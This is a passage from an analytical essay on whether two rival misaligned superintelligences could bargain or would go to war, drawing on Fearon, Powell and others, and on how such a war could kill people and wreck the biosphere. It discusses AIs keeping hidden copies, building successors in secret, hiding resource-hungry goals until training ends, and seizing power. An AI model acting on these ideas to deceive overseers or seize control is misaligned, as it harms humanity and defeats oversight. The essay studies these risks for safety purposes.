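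Fearon notes that strategic territory, like the Finnish islands, can look indivisible for this reason. Since small transfers of power are safer than sudden ones, the AIs might be able to share the Earth by dividing its power plants, factories and launches into small, equal lots, or by putting both AIs' cargo on every ship.

Whether two rival AIs could share security depends on weapons. Both can be safe if defence is much easier than attack, or if each can retaliate after being attacked, but not if an AI is safe only when it can destroy its rival.

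The final say over new AIs might be the hardest thing to share, because an AI that had it could reject any that weren't loyal to it. Goldstein sees a similar problem with an off-switch that would let people shut AIs down, because AIs that accepted one would be agreeing to become weaker.

Two AIs could give each other a veto over building new AIs. If they disagreed about a new AI, they would keep the ones they already had and miss some useful improvements. Either might also cheat by building in secret. They might also be able to bargain over the details of a new AI instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that AIs might negotiate the model spec of a jointly trained successor, which is the document that sets out how it should behave. A model spec has many clauses, so an AI could concede one in exchange for another.

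### Drawing lots for sole control

Suppose that, despite all this, only one AI can have control, and two equal rivals agree to draw lots for it. War is worth 0.4 to each and a fair draw is worth 0.5, so both prefer the draw. A wins the draw. B now has no control, but it still has all its forces and a 50% chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 0.4 to B and accepting the result is worth nothing, so B attacks. Both AIs can see this in advance. A draw followed by a war is worth 0.4 to each, the same as a war without a draw.

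This is the same difficulty as with the ten-sided die. Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site.

If the AIs could divide the prize, they wouldn't need a commitment here. Each would hold half, which is worth more than the 0.4 either could expect from war, so neither would attack unless striking first gave it a large enough advantage. An indivisible stake is dangerous because it rules out a deal that both sides would keep without having to trust each other.

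To make the draw work, the AIs would have to change what the loser could gain by fighting. After the draw, the loser attacks if

q − c > s,

where q is its chance of winning a war at that point, c is everything it would lose by attacking, and s is what it gets if it accepts the result. In the example, q is 0.5, c is 0.1 and s is 0. The AIs could change any of the three:

- They could disarm the loser until q was no more than 0.1.
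- They could arrange an extra penalty of 0.4 for attacking, although it is hard to punish an AI that has already lost everything.
- They could give the loser something else worth 0.4. The winner would still have 0.6, but this is possible only if the AIs have something else to trade.

A mixture could also work. If the AIs reduced q to 0.3, added a penalty of 0.1 and gave the loser a consolation prize worth 0.1, the loser would have no reason to attack.

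The AIs would have to disarm before the draw, because afterwards the loser would refuse. Before the draw, each has the same chance of winning and the same reason to agree. They could hand their forces over to a system, perhaps a jointly built successor, that neither controlled and that would obey the winner. Hidden forces would be a problem here too. If going to war would lower the payoff of the draw's loser by 0.1, that AI must not keep enough hidden copies or weapons to have more than a 10% chance of winning the war. If war would lower its payoff by only 0.01, the limit is 1%. The smaller this loss, the more thorough the disarmament has to be.

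Alternatively, each AI could rewrite itself before the draw so that it would accept losing, if its rival could verify that the change was permanent.

Fearon also suggests taking turns with an indivisible prize, but this would need at least as much enforcement. If A controlled the Earth for the first century, it could use that time to make sure B never got its turn.

Clifton's list of causes counts indivisibility separately only when no lottery is possible, which seems very unlikely for two superintelligences.

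### Goals that make sharing worthless

An AI's goal could also make a share of the universe useless to it, even if the universe were easy to divide. Suppose each AI wants to build all the matter in the reachable universe into one structure and sees no value in an unfinished one. Half the matter is then worth nothing to either, but a fair draw for all of it is still worth 0.5 to each and war 0.4, so Powell's argument applies here too. A draw would also work if only one AI had such a goal and the other valued every galaxy equally, because the second AI would value an even chance of everything as much as half the universe.

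Many all-or-nothing goals would be easier to satisfy than this. An AI that needs 30% of the universe, and has no use for more, can coexist with one that needs 60%. An AI that wants every atom of gold can have it all if its rival wants only starlight. Such goals conflict only if together they require more of something than exists.

Dividing control is harder when an AI objects to its rival's goal being served anywhere. This differs from spite, because the AI would object to the result whoever produced it. Suppose B wants to fill galaxies with fiction, and A's training has made it hate anything untrue. If A minds a galaxy of fiction as much as it values a galaxy of its own, each galaxy it concedes is twice as great a loss as before, so the cost of war matters half as much by comparison. If each side is equally likely to win, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.45. If A minds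 a galaxy of fiction ten times as much as it values one of its own, that minimum is about 0.49. B will still let A have up to 0.6, so a deal is possible in both cases.

There may be no deal that both sides prefer to war if one side's objection is absolute. Suppose A cares only that no fiction exists anywhere, and B cares only about producing it. An empty universe then suits A as well as a victory. If a war has a 40% chance of A winning, a 40% chance of B winning and a 20% chance of leaving nothing, A gets what it wants with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A deal that both prefer to war would have to give A more than 0.6 and B more than 0.4, which is impossible because the probabilities would sum to more than 1. Powell's argument requires fighting to destroy something that each side values, and here it destroys nothing that A values.

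Even this result is fragile. If B's victory would leave it with only 90% of the universe, war is worth 0.36 to B, and both AIs would prefer a random draw with odds of 62 to 38 in A's favour. A deal also becomes possible if A has any other goal that a war could damage. For no deal to be possible, A would have to object to what B wants more than it values anything it could build or protect, and B would have to want nothing else. Two AIs could have such goals, but only by an unlikely coincidence.

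### What remains once the AIs can commit

If two superintelligences can bind themselves to an agreement, indivisible stakes do little to explain why they would fight. They could draw lots for anything they couldn't split or trade, and they would gain from doing so unless their objection to the rival's goal was nearly absolute.

Even if the AIs could divide the prize, they might not reach a deal, because they could still make incompatible commitments. In DiGiovanni's model, incompatible commitments don't always lead to war, since an AI might have said it would leave the resource alone if the talks failed.

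If the AIs can't bind themselves to an agreement, indivisibility adds to the danger of war mainly on Earth and at the start. They could divide distant galaxies so that each had something to lose by fighting, but they might not be able to do the same with the factories and launch sites they would need to reach those galaxies.

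## How the size of the stakes changes the room for a deal

Two AIs that can divide the universe galaxy by galaxy still have to find a division that both prefer to war. In Fearon's model, the range of such divisions, as a share of the prize, equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting divided by the prize's value. If a war would destroy $10 billion of property, this bargaining range is 10% of the prize when the prize is worth $100 billion, but only 0.01% when it is worth $100 trillion. The reachable universe is far larger than any prize states have fought over, and the AIs would at first be fighting for it on a single planet, so their bargaining range could be very narrow.

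### What a war confined to Earth would cost

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. These contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure in the same range, about 2 × 10^21 stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. A war that ruined the whole Solar System would therefore destroy at most about one part in 10^21 of the prize.

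The delay would be a larger loss. A war that wrecked factories and launch sites would postpone the winner's departure while the expansion of the universe carried galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one part in five billion of the total, so losing 1% would take 50 million years. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reasons from the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years. It concludes that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worth accepting to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kept humanity from ever settling space by one percentage point. This implies that each year of delay loses less than about one part in a billion of the future's value.

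If a war set the winner back ten years, the winner would lose two parts in a billion of the universe, or about 30 galaxies. Two evenly matched AIs would each lose one part in a billion on average. Both would still prefer a deal to war, but the deals they both preferred would differ by at most about 30 galaxies out of 20 billion.

Slower ships would lose the winner many more galaxies than a late launch would. The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so ships that were 1% slower would reach about 3% fewer galaxies, the same loss as a delay of roughly 150 million years. But a winner that had lost its best designs could work them out again before launching, since waiting would lose it so few galaxies.

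This estimate assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, and that the AIs don't care when they get their galaxies. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose about 40% of the value of any prize through a ten-year delay. It would also care very little about galaxies that its ships would take millions of years to reach. For such an AI, the prize is effectively the Earth and its surroundings, which a war could ruin. Impatient AIs would therefore lose much more of what they value in this war than patient ones would.

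### How a narrow range lets small problems cause a war

A narrow bargaining range doesn't cause a war by itself. If both AIs know the odds and can hold each other to a deal, a range of 30 galaxies leaves enough room for one. But anything else that might upset the deal now only has to outweigh a loss of two parts in a billion.

In the earlier example of hidden strength, war cost each side 5% of the stake, and A gambled on a low offer if it thought B was more than 20% likely to be weak. If war costs each side a billionth of the stake, that threshold falls to about five in a billion. The table gives the threshold for other delays.

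| Delay caused by the war | Part of the universe lost | Chance that B is weak at which A gambles |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| Ten years | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 200 million |
| A thousand years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2 million |
| A million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 5% |

It is hard to imagine an inspection thorough enough to reduce A's doubts to a few parts in a billion. Oddly, the model also predicts that A will make the low offer even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that B is weak, and so is almost certain that B will refuse and fight. A does this because that chance of getting an extra 40% of the universe from a weak B is worth 200 times the cost of the war.

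The other causes of war become just as sensitive. A declining AI is sure to strike if its chance of winning will fall by more than about two in a billion, and a first-strike advantage larger than that leaves no division that both AIs would keep. When two evenly matched AIs agree to split the universe equally, A does better to fight if it thinks there is more than a two-in-a-billion chance that B will later cheat it out of its whole share. Even the burden of deterrence that Powell describes could start a war if it took more than two parts in a billion of each AI's resources.

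A larger prize doesn't make every kind of uncertainty more dangerous, though. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a university lecture based on Fearon's model, describes a nation that seizes territory from a neighbour without knowing how costly war would be for the neighbour. The neighbour's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of the stake. If the first nation is not too strong, the chance of war is (1 − c)/2, where c is its own cost of war as a share of the stake. That is 40% if c is 0.2 and almost 50% if c is close to zero.

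Suppose the prize grows so much that both nations' costs, and the range of costs the neighbour might have, shrink to a billionth of their former size as a share of the prize. The first nation then goes only a billionth as far beyond the neighbour's fair odds, and the chance of war stays the same. So a huge prize raises the risk only if some source of trouble doesn't shrink with the costs. Doubt about a rival's strength is one such source, because the rival's chance of winning is no easier to estimate when there are more galaxies to win. In the lecture, adding hidden strength raises the chance of war from about 21% to 34% even with ordinary costs, averaged over all the possible odds and costs.

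### Reasons a war might cost more

These figures assume that somebody wins. If a war had even a small chance of destroying both AIs, along with everything else that could leave the Earth, that chance would matter far more than the delay. On Ord's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of this is as bad as a 5,000-year delay. A 1% chance would make the bargaining range 1% wide, and A would then gamble on a low offer only if it thought B was more than about 2.5% likely to be weak.

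The chance of mutual destruction depends on the AIs' weapons and on how well they can hide. If each AI has hidden copies of itself, one war is unlikely to destroy every copy. The copies make it hard for either AI to win, and they also make it more likely that one of the AIs will eventually reach space.

The war might also spread beyond the Earth. *Against the Empire* (2008) questions whether civilisations would normally colonise the galaxy, partly because costs "rise astronomically" for a coloniser that has to take occupied sites by force. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), on deterrence between civilisations around different stars, assumes that no defence is certain to work and notes that remote habitats or colony ships might escape a first strike. If the loser on Earth had launched even one ship beforehand, the winner might later have to fight for galaxies it had expected to settle unopposed. Ord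 adds that a war in one place could spread to others for as long as groups of galaxies can still reach each other, about 150 billion years.

The resources used up by fighting in space could grow in proportion to the prize. In a simple model, each AI can spend as much of the prize as it likes on weapons, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one AI spends a quarter of the prize, the other does best to spend a quarter too, so the war uses up half of the prize. War is then worth 25% of the prize to each AI, and the bargaining range runs from 25% to 75%, however large the prize is.

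But an AI can't use galaxies in a war before it reaches them. In the first weeks, everything the two AIs own is on Earth, and they could destroy all of it without noticeably reducing the prize. This reply therefore depends on whether the first war is decisive. If the leader could destroy the follower before anything had left the planet, the leader would lose little by fighting. If both already had ships on the way, each would have much more to lose. So the follower would have good reason to launch something early, and the leader would have good reason to attack before it could.

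### Whether cheap delay leaves time to negotiate

The same figures that make the losses from war small relative to the stakes also make the losses from delay small. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of a successful launch by as little as one part in five billion. Two AIs could spend a century examining each other's code and carefully building a successor, and lose only about one part in 50 million of the universe. That delay would be worthwhile if it avoided almost any real risk of losing everything.

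Two AIs lose little by negotiating for a century only if both stop growing while they talk. Otherwise, an AI in relative decline would lose far more from its worsening odds in a war than from the galaxies that move out of reach during the delay. As with any freeze, they might not be able to set up the monitoring in time.

For a deal to be worthwhile, the AIs also have to lose less by negotiating than by fighting. If a war would delay the winner by ten years and the talks would take a hundred, fighting would be the quicker way into space. The AIs could avoid this delay by starting to settle space during the talks under a temporary division, but they would have to agree on that division first.

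If delay destroys little of what is at stake, holding out is also a poor way for B to prove its strength. When delay brings heavy losses, a side that refuses offers for months shows that it can bear them. In the example of hidden strength, though, a weak B could get 0.6 of the universe instead of 0.2 if A mistook it for a strong one. It would gain by holding out until two thirds of the reachable universe had been lost, which on Ord's figures would take between one and ten billion years. A would therefore learn nothing if B refused every offer for a thousand years.

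### How much each AI values a larger share

This assumes that an AI values the last galaxy as much as the first. If it doesn't, the physical resources lost in the war hardly matter.

Suppose a war would destroy nothing and give each AI an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If an AI values a share of the universe at the square root of that share, as in the merger example, it values a certain quarter as much as the war, so it prefers any certain share above 25% to fighting. If both AIs have these preferences, the bargaining range runs from 25% to 75%.

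If both sides value every galaxy equally, each wants at least 50% of them, so an even split is the only division both would accept. If both value a share at the square of its size, each demands about 71%, so no fixed division works and only a lottery could satisfy both.

Under an equal split, each AI might worry about later losing its whole share. The last column of the table gives the largest chance of this loss that an AI would accept before it preferred to fight.

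| Value of a share x | Smallest share an AI accepts | Range for A's share | Largest tolerable risk of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% to 99.9% | 46% |
| Square root of x | 25% | 25% to 75% | 29% |
| x^0.99 | 49.65% | 49.65% to 50.35% | 0.7% |
| x | 50% | 50% only | None |
| x^2 | 71% | None | None |

An AI that valued a share x at x^0.99 would be almost impossible to tell apart from one that valued every galaxy equally. Yet two such AIs would have a bargaining range 0.7% wide, more than three million times as wide as the range a ten-year delay would give them. An exponent of 1.000000003 would mean only a tiny taste for risk, but it would cancel the loss from the ten-year delay and leave no division that both AIs preferred to fighting.

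Risk-seeking AIs are less of a problem when war is costly. In an example from *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, one nation has a 40% chance of winning, and war costs each nation a fifth of the stake. If both nations value a share of the stake at its square root, they both prefer 80% of the possible splits to war. That falls to 40% if they value a share in proportion to its size, and to about 12% if they are risk-seeking and value it at its size to the power of 1.5. By an exponent of 2, no such splits remain.

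Risk aversion also matters less when one side is much stronger, because a leader that is almost certain to win has little risk to avoid. If both AIs value a share at its square root and A wins a costless war with probability p, the bargaining range is 2p(1 − p) wide. That is 50% of the stakes at even odds, 18% if A has a 90% chance of winning and 2% if A has a 99% chance.

One cautious AI may be enough for a deal. If A values a share at its square and an equally strong B values it at its square root, A will accept no less than 71% and B no less than 25%, which leaves about 4% to bargain over. But B's caution leads it to accept a deal that gives it at most 29%, although it is as strong as A. B would do better if A thought it was less cautious.

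This brings back the problem of private information. Suppose A values every galaxy equally and doesn't know whether B would accept 25% or would hold out for 50%. With a costless war, A loses nothing by offering 25%, because if B refuses, A can expect 50% from war, the same share it would have kept by offering 50%. A therefore makes the low offer if it thinks there is any chance that B is cautious. If A is cautious too, and values a share at its square root, it makes the low offer only if it thinks B is more than 57% likely to accept. A wide range of possible deals is therefore much better at preventing war when the side making the offer is also cautious.

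Caution also discourages the early demands that could lead to incompatible commitments. In the earlier game of 60% demands, suppose war destroys nothing. If both AIs value every galaxy equally, each does better by committing to its demand, regardless of what it expects its rival to do. If they value a share at its square root, each commits only if it thinks the rival is less than 34% likely to commit.

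### Which preferences a misaligned AI might have

The simplest goals leave no room for a deal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and can make the same number from every galaxy, has no reason to prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to a 50% chance of all of it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for making such AIs safer, notes that people would have to offer this AI more than half the universe to stop it from attempting a takeover with a 50% chance of success.

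Human preferences are more cautious, at least about money. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But he adds that advanced technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that the value of these need not decline sharply as people get more of them. An AI that picked up something like human values could therefore still want most of the universe.

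A mixture of goals may be more likely than either extreme. Some of an AI's goals might take few resources to satisfy, such as keeping a record of its own history, while the value it gets from the rest grows with every galaxy it holds. If the easily satisfied part makes up a fraction s of the total value of winning, and an AI that loses the war gets none of it, two such AIs with even odds of winning have a bargaining range s/(1 − s) wide. If that part is worth 1% of the total, the range is about 1% wide, and if it is worth 10%, about 11%. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen (2026) proposes satisfying such wishes in today's AIs so that they have less reason to misbehave. Two rival AIs with similar wishes would have a reason to keep the peace.

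Forethought wants developers to go further and train AIs to be averse to risk. It models an AI that values w dollars' worth of resources at 1 − e^(−αw), where a higher α means that additional resources lose value faster. At α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Two such AIs with even odds of winning a war would each accept a guaranteed payment of about $69 instead of fighting. If α were 10,000 times smaller, each would accept about $690,000. Both amounts are tiny compared with the value of a galaxy, so the bargaining range would cover practically the whole universe.

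Risk-averse AIs would still need to trust each other. If an AI thinks it is less likely to receive its share than to win the war, no share is large enough to make it accept the deal. Forethought therefore expects risk-averse AIs to care more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. Two evenly matched risk-averse AIs would need to be just over 50% confident that the deal would hold, whereas AIs that value every galaxy equally would need to be almost certain. But an AI with a much higher α might cheat in small ways that would frighten its rival, because it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than keep an agreement with a slightly better than even chance of paying $394.

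Some evidence suggests that training can make models cautious. Forethought cites an experiment in which one training pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as averse to risk. It also reports early experiments in which caution that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. However, the models made these choices in tests, and no test can offer a model a real chance to win the universe. Language models also give unstable advice about nuclear weapons, which is a reason to doubt that their choices in tests reflect settled preferences.

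One of the proposal's defenders, in a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, is unsure whether training could make superintelligences reliably risk-averse in situations so unlike their training, but is somewhat more hopeful about weaker AIs. Forethought also accepts that training may push AIs towards wanting large amounts of resources, and that an AI that already wanted them might hide this until training was over. In the scenario, the makers of both AIs failed to give them the intended goals, which gives reason to doubt that they made them risk-averse. They might still have done so, because risk aversion is easier to reward accurately and leaves a wider margin for error.

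A superintelligence might also abandon caution by reasoning that if many copies of it face separate gambles, the wins and losses average out, so the copies should all agree to ignore the risk. Forethought points out that this argument wouldn't sway an AI with the formula Forethought recommends, because such an AI dislikes the whole set of gambles if it dislikes each one. Even for other kinds of caution, the argument has less force here, since a war for the universe is one gamble that all of an AI's copies win or lose together.

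How much value an AI thinks already exists could matter more. Ord notes that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue beyond the part of the universe we could reach. Consider an AI that values the square root of the total amount of everything it likes, wherever it is, and believes that the rest of the cosmos already contains a hundred times as much of it as the reachable universe could ever hold. Winning the war would raise that total by only 1%, and the AI would be nearly risk-neutral over so small a change. Two such AIs with even odds of winning would have a bargaining range about 0.12% wide instead of 50%. An AI that followed Forethought's formula would be just as cautious as before, because under that formula its attitude to risk doesn't depend on how much it already has.

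## How fighting between AIs could kill people and wreck the biosphere

A war between AIs could ruin the only planet people live on, even if the winner lost just a few dozen galaxies out of 20 billion. Neither AI would have to intend to kill anyone, since most of the harm could come from what each did to beat the other, including the industry it built to stay ahead.

Discussions of this harm often conflate three outcomes with different causes. Mass death means a large part of humanity dies but enough people survive to rebuild. Human extinction means nobody survives, or too few to carry on. Destruction of the biosphere means the loss of most species and the ecosystems they form. For comparison, five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years each wiped out more than 75% of species, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

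Any of these can happen without the others. A disease that infected only people could kill everyone and leave the forests intact. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the reverse case, in which AIs boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter.

### Attacks on cities and infrastructure

A superintelligence runs on chips and electricity, so its rival's obvious targets are data centres, chip factories and power stations. People depend on many of these too. A power station that supplies a data centre may also supply a city's water pumps and hospitals. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), food, water, energy and financial systems are closely linked and built for efficiency instead of resilience, so even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures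 far outside the blast zone. Non-nuclear sabotage could probably cause similarly widespread failures if it shut down large power grids for months.

Hidden copies give an attacker a reason to spread the damage. A leader that can't tell which building holds the follower's last copy may find it easier to cut power to a whole region.

Studies of nuclear war give a rough idea of what AIs could do with weapons that already exist. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation of a relatively small, regional war that puts five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the climate effects last about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material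 carried by the soot falls in the southern hemisphere.

Larger wars could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the abstract of his Stanford lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon puts deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions and says the collapse of farming could kill ten times as many.

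These figures are disputed. Another team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expects less soot and a milder outcome, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists are divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) attributes the wide range of estimates to uncertainty that accumulates at each step, from the choice of targets to the fires, the smoke, the climate and the harvests. The report also criticises many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than states now have.

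The cooling depends on what burns, and a war between AIs might have different targets. Strikes on isolated data centres would produce much less smoke than strikes on cities.

The harm to other species would be serious but probably short of the worst mass extinctions. *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* predicts that 12–14% of marine and land animal species will go extinct without a nuclear war and 28–31% with a major one, or 43–51% in the worst case. The National Academies warn that smoke could thin the ozone layer and that the light available to marine life could fall by as much as half. Sudden cooling would leave species little time to adapt.

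### Disease

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, while epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Engineered diseases could be worse, although estimates of the danger differ widely.

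Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

Disease doesn't damage machines, so an AI at war would gain from spreading it mainly if its rival still needed people. A disease that killed people would do little direct harm to the biosphere. If anything, many wild species would benefit from the sudden absence of people.

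### People as a rival's assets

In the early weeks each AI would rely on people to run power stations, operate chip factories and carry out repairs, so its rival would see these people as part of the enemy's war effort. If an AI needed only a few thousand specialists, its rival might try to kill or recruit just those, but if the AI depended on a whole national economy, hundreds of millions of people would be at risk.

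This danger should shrink as robots take over people's work, because an AI gains nothing by killing people its rival no longer needs. But the rival would then also have less reason to protect them.

AIs might have other reasons to target people. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out some of the threats. He thinks killing most people might also be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, whereas a very powerful one could neutralise people using almost no resources. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another. Each of two AIs at war would have particular reason to fear this, because the new one could side with its enemy.

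Many of these deaths could come from failed attempts to gain power. Redwood Research points out that if many AIs are competing for power, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from killing people on a huge scale. A losing AI might also see causing a catastrophe as its best remaining chance.

### What superintelligence might add

The studies of nuclear war and disease estimate the most damage that known weapons could do, but superintelligences could do more. The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads because governments chose to build that many. Two AIs with automated factories could build more, or develop weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

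A catastrophe on this scale would probably end a human war, because it would destroy the governments and supplies that armies need, but AIs that no longer relied on people could keep fighting through a famine or a pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the worst past mass extinctions probably came from several stresses that reinforced one another. A long war could combine failed harvests, disease and ruined infrastructure in the same way.

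Superior intelligence could also reduce the damage, because an AI that knew exactly where its rival's computers were would not need to burn the city around them.

### Land, power and materials

An AI could kill people by taking what they need to live, even if it never attacked them. Christiano argues that AIs at war might have to grab resources from people to win, and he thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. At first, the AIs would mostly want electricity, fuel, metals and factories. People would lose these just as the war disrupted supplies of everything else.

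Land would become the bigger problem if the AIs' industry kept growing. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, averaged over day and night, and land makes up 29% of the Earth's surface. If clouds and air blocked none of this light, the AIs could get about 10,000 terawatts by covering all land with solar panels that turned 20% of the sunlight reaching them into useful power.

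That limit is 500 times what humanity uses now, but it is only nine doublings away. After seven doublings, the panels would already need a quarter of the land. Farmland and forests would disappear long before the AIs reached the limit. Clouds would lower the limit, although the AIs could also put panels on the sea.

Living things are also a source of fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could burn the biosphere only once, but it might still want that energy if it ran short of power in the middle of a war.

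### Waste heat from industrial growth

Power from other sources, such as nuclear fusion, would take up less land but warm the planet directly, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. This heat hardly matters now, since the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun, 6,000 times as much as humanity uses. After thirteen doublings, energy use would be more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

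Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much a planet would warm. It has to radiate away as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If S is the sunlight absorbed and H is the waste heat, a planet that starts at temperature T warms by

T × [(1 + H/S)^(1/4) − 1].

The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. When waste heat equals absorbed sunlight, the planet has to radiate twice as much, so its temperature must rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average would rise by 54°C, to 69°C. The table shows when the Earth would pass the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

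| Average warming | What it could do | Waste heat, in terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Cause a global collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 9 |
| 12°C | Make much of the land too hot for people and most other mammals | 21,000 | 10 |
| 42°C | Cause the Earth to start losing its water | 87,000 | 12 |
| 54°C | Bring waste heat level with absorbed sunlight | 120,000 | 13 |

If energy use doubled every month, the Earth would reach the first threshold in nine months and the last in about 13. If it doubled every year, reaching them would take nine years and about 13 years. Balbi and Lingam put average growth since industrialisation at 2% a year. At that rate, energy use doubles every 35 years, and waste heat would take about 440 years to match sunlight.

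Monthly and yearly doublings are assumptions, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could build machines that fast. But the result depends much more on the speed of growth than on the starting point. If the AIs began with only 1% of the world's energy supply, they would need about seven more doublings, which would take seven months at the monthly rate and seven years at the yearly rate.

Warming would rise from less than 1°C after six doublings to 6°C after nine, so most of it would come at the end. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a much more plausible danger than an AI's solar collectors blocking out the Sun.

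The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would settle, but the oceans would delay the warming. If waste heat output doubled every month, all the heat released by the time output matched sunlight would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by only about 3°C. Two more months of doubling would bring that to about 12°C, and the land would heat faster. If output doubled every year, the delay would make less difference. But Balbi and Lingam think their formula probably underestimates the final warming, because it ignores effects such as changes in the atmosphere.

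Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they still warm the planet by absorbing light it would have reflected. On Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels over the whole surface would warm it by about 27°C. The AIs could avoid both kinds of warming by moving their industry into space, but Soares points out that the biosphere would freeze if that industry grew large enough to block the Sun.

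Waste heat would matter little in a war that ended in a few weeks, but it could become dangerous in a long rivalry, in which an AI that stopped growing would fall behind while its rival kept heating the planet they share. Redwood Research lists a massive industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate among the conditions under which an AI's slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough to save them.

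### From mass death to extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND tried to describe how an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead, and that people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate extreme warming. In every case, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep running without humans. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

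A war between superintelligences would create some of these conditions. Each AI would already be trying to control factories and weapons and to stop depending on people. But a few hundred thousand scattered survivors would hardly affect who won, so neither AI would have much reason to hunt them down during the fighting.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that once people had lost control, an AI could kill the survivors at any time in the following billions of years. This seems right, but it means extinction would depend mostly on what the winner wants after the war.

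Industrial growth is also an exception to Vermeer's claim about accidents, because his team did not consider an economy hundreds of times the size of today's. Waste heat from such an economy could make the planet unlivable even if nobody intended extinction. Survivors would need cooled shelters and food, which people might not be able to provide for themselves if an AI did not.

| Route | Mass death | Human extinction | Destruction of the biosphere |
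|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attacks on cities | Very likely | Unlikely | Severe damage, probably short of destruction |
| Long failure of power, water and food supplies | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Engineered disease | Likely | Possible with deliberate follow-up | Unlikely |
| Attacks on people a rival needs | Possible | Unlikely without a further motive | Unlikely |
| Solar panels on most of the land | Very likely, through lost farmland | Possible if nobody feeds the survivors | Likely on land |
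| Waste heat after nine or more doublings | Very likely | Possible without shelters | Likely |

The entries are rough judgements, and two routes together could do more harm than either alone. Still, the main danger from ordinary weapons is mass death, and industrial growth is the most direct way to lose the biosphere.

### A quiet war

Kokotajlo has suggested that a war between AIs might destroy very little. He sees a possible trend in human history towards treating the losers of wars less brutally. Hunter-gatherers often killed the men of a defeated tribe and enslaved the women. Farming societies sometimes did the same, but sometimes made the losers pay tribute. Modern states have rules against massacring or enslaving an enemy's citizens. AIs might continue the trend by fighting with manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking until one of them saw that it was "checkmated" and gave in. The loser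 would survive with less influence over the future, and perhaps no property would be destroyed.

He offers this as speculation. The trend is also doubtful, since the two world wars came after most of the progress he describes, and rules did not stop states from bombing cities. A quiet war is still plausible, because an AI that knew it would lose might surrender for a small share.

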